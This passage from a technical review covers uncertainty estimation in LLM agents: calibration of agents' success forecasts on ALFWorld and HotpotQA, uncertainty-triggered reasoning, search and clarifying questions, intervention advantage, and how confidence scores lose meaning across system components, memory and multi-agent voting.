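On ALFWorld, the step number was a far better predictor than the agents' forecasts on both measures. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 45 will probably fail, and the forecasts did not reflect this. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, because it tended to give higher chances of success to runs that went on to fail. On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen2.5-32B were too small to be conclusive after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number, which was no better than guessing (AUROC 0.495). But Gemini's calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.248, more than 0.2 above the baseline's.

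The calibration comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because the researchers fitted it to labelled runs but used the agents' forecasts as given. Recalibrating the forecasts on labelled runs removed most of the difference in calibration but did not make them rank runs well. For Llama, recalibration reduced the TC-ECE to below 0.001 by making the forecasts nearly constant.

All four models were overconfident late in their runs. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. A single recalibration curve for all steps reduced the model's TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their individual actions throughout, while their late forecasts for the whole task were much too high. Developers therefore have to calibrate the two kinds of confidence separately and check the results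 at each stage of the task.

A late warning may also be of little use. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The models' average confidence in the mistaken action was about 0.85. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but at most 10% went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder games may cause both more errors and more failures, so the error itself may not fully explain the low success rate.

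### When to think longer, search or ask

A system can also use uncertainty to decide what to do next. Zhang and colleagues describe UnCert-CoT, which checks the model's token probabilities at the start of each new line of code. If uncertainty is high, the model reasons before writing the line. Otherwise, it writes the line directly. Another method, MUR, tracks uncertainty over the whole line of reasoning and uses extra computation on the uncertain parts. According to the survey, it cut computation by more than half while improving accuracy. Methods with a fixed threshold are simpler, but a badly chosen threshold makes the model reason too much or too little.

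An agent can use the same approach to decide when to search. UALA, a method that both surveys describe, accepts the model's direct answer if its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise lets the agent use tools. FLARE drafts the next sentence of an answer and searches if any token in the draft has a low probability. A system that can also abstain after searching needs a second threshold. Lin and colleagues describe work by Jia and colleagues that sets both thresholds together, because the questions that reach the search stage are harder for the model, and a threshold tuned on ordinary questions would not suit them.

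When a request is unclear, the agent also has to decide what to ask. In the method of Deng and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues also cover, the agent chooses the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention, and asks it only if the expected reduction is worth interrupting the user. Suppose a request has four equally likely meanings, which gives an entropy of 1.39 nats. A question that separates two meanings from the other two reduces the entropy by 0.69 nats, while one that only confirms or rules out a single meaning reduces it by 0.56 nats on average.

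A tool call with a plausible but wrong argument, such as the wrong customer number, can return a normal result. Zhang and colleagues note that most methods decide whether to call a tool but do not deal with errors in its output. Sampling is also harder to apply to actions than to answers, because differently worded database queries may return the same data, and identical calls may return different data if something has changed in between. Some actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, can't be repeated just to measure agreement.

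Whether to intervene depends on how much it would help as well as on the risk of failure, so even an accurate estimate of the risk is not enough. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called intervention advantage, the expected benefit of stepping in compared with continuing. Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of failure, and that a failure counts as a loss of 10 units and a question to the user as a loss of 1. In one run, the answer would reduce the chance of failure to 10%, so asking would reduce the expected loss from failure by 3 units. In the other, the agent has already emailed the wrong person and the answer would change nothing. A threshold on the chance of failure would treat both runs the same way. To use intervention advantage, a developer has to estimate what each intervention would achieve, and Lin and colleagues say there is not yet a standard way to do this.

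### What a score loses between components

Uncertainty scores often pass through several programs before anyone acts on them. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve a laptop exception for a contractor. The system finds passages about employees but very little about contractors. A model drafts an answer, and the system decides whether to send it to a human reviewer, show it with a warning or show it without one. An audit log records the confidence level.

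Suppose the model's confidence in its draft is 0.72 and the system passes anything above 0.70. The next component receives only the word "pass", which doesn't show that the draft barely qualified. The 0.72 may also have measured only how well the draft matched the retrieved passages. If the log then records "verified answer", an auditor could conclude that the policy covers contractors, even though no component checked that.

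Xia and colleagues recommend describing each score by what it is about, how the system uses it, where it is recorded, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the score passes to another component, even if the number stays the same. They point out that a human overseer cannot restore a score that was lost between two components. Developers can use their scheme to describe systems and find such losses, but they still have to test whether keeping the extra information improves decisions.

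Memory can cause the same loss over a longer period. If an agent stores a guess without a confidence estimate, it may later retrieve the guess as a fact. Lin and colleagues found few methods designed to decide what an agent should store or delete, or how much it should rely on its stored notes. Entries also need a date, since information that was correct when stored may no longer be true.

When several agents work together, copied answers can look like independent confirmation. Suppose three agents each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. If the agents work independently and all agree, they are right 93% of the time. If two of them copy the third, their shared answer is right only 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates whether an agent would have voted differently without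 seeing the others' messages, and gives less weight to votes that depend on those messages. A simpler precaution is to record each agent's answer before it sees any others. Even then, agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.
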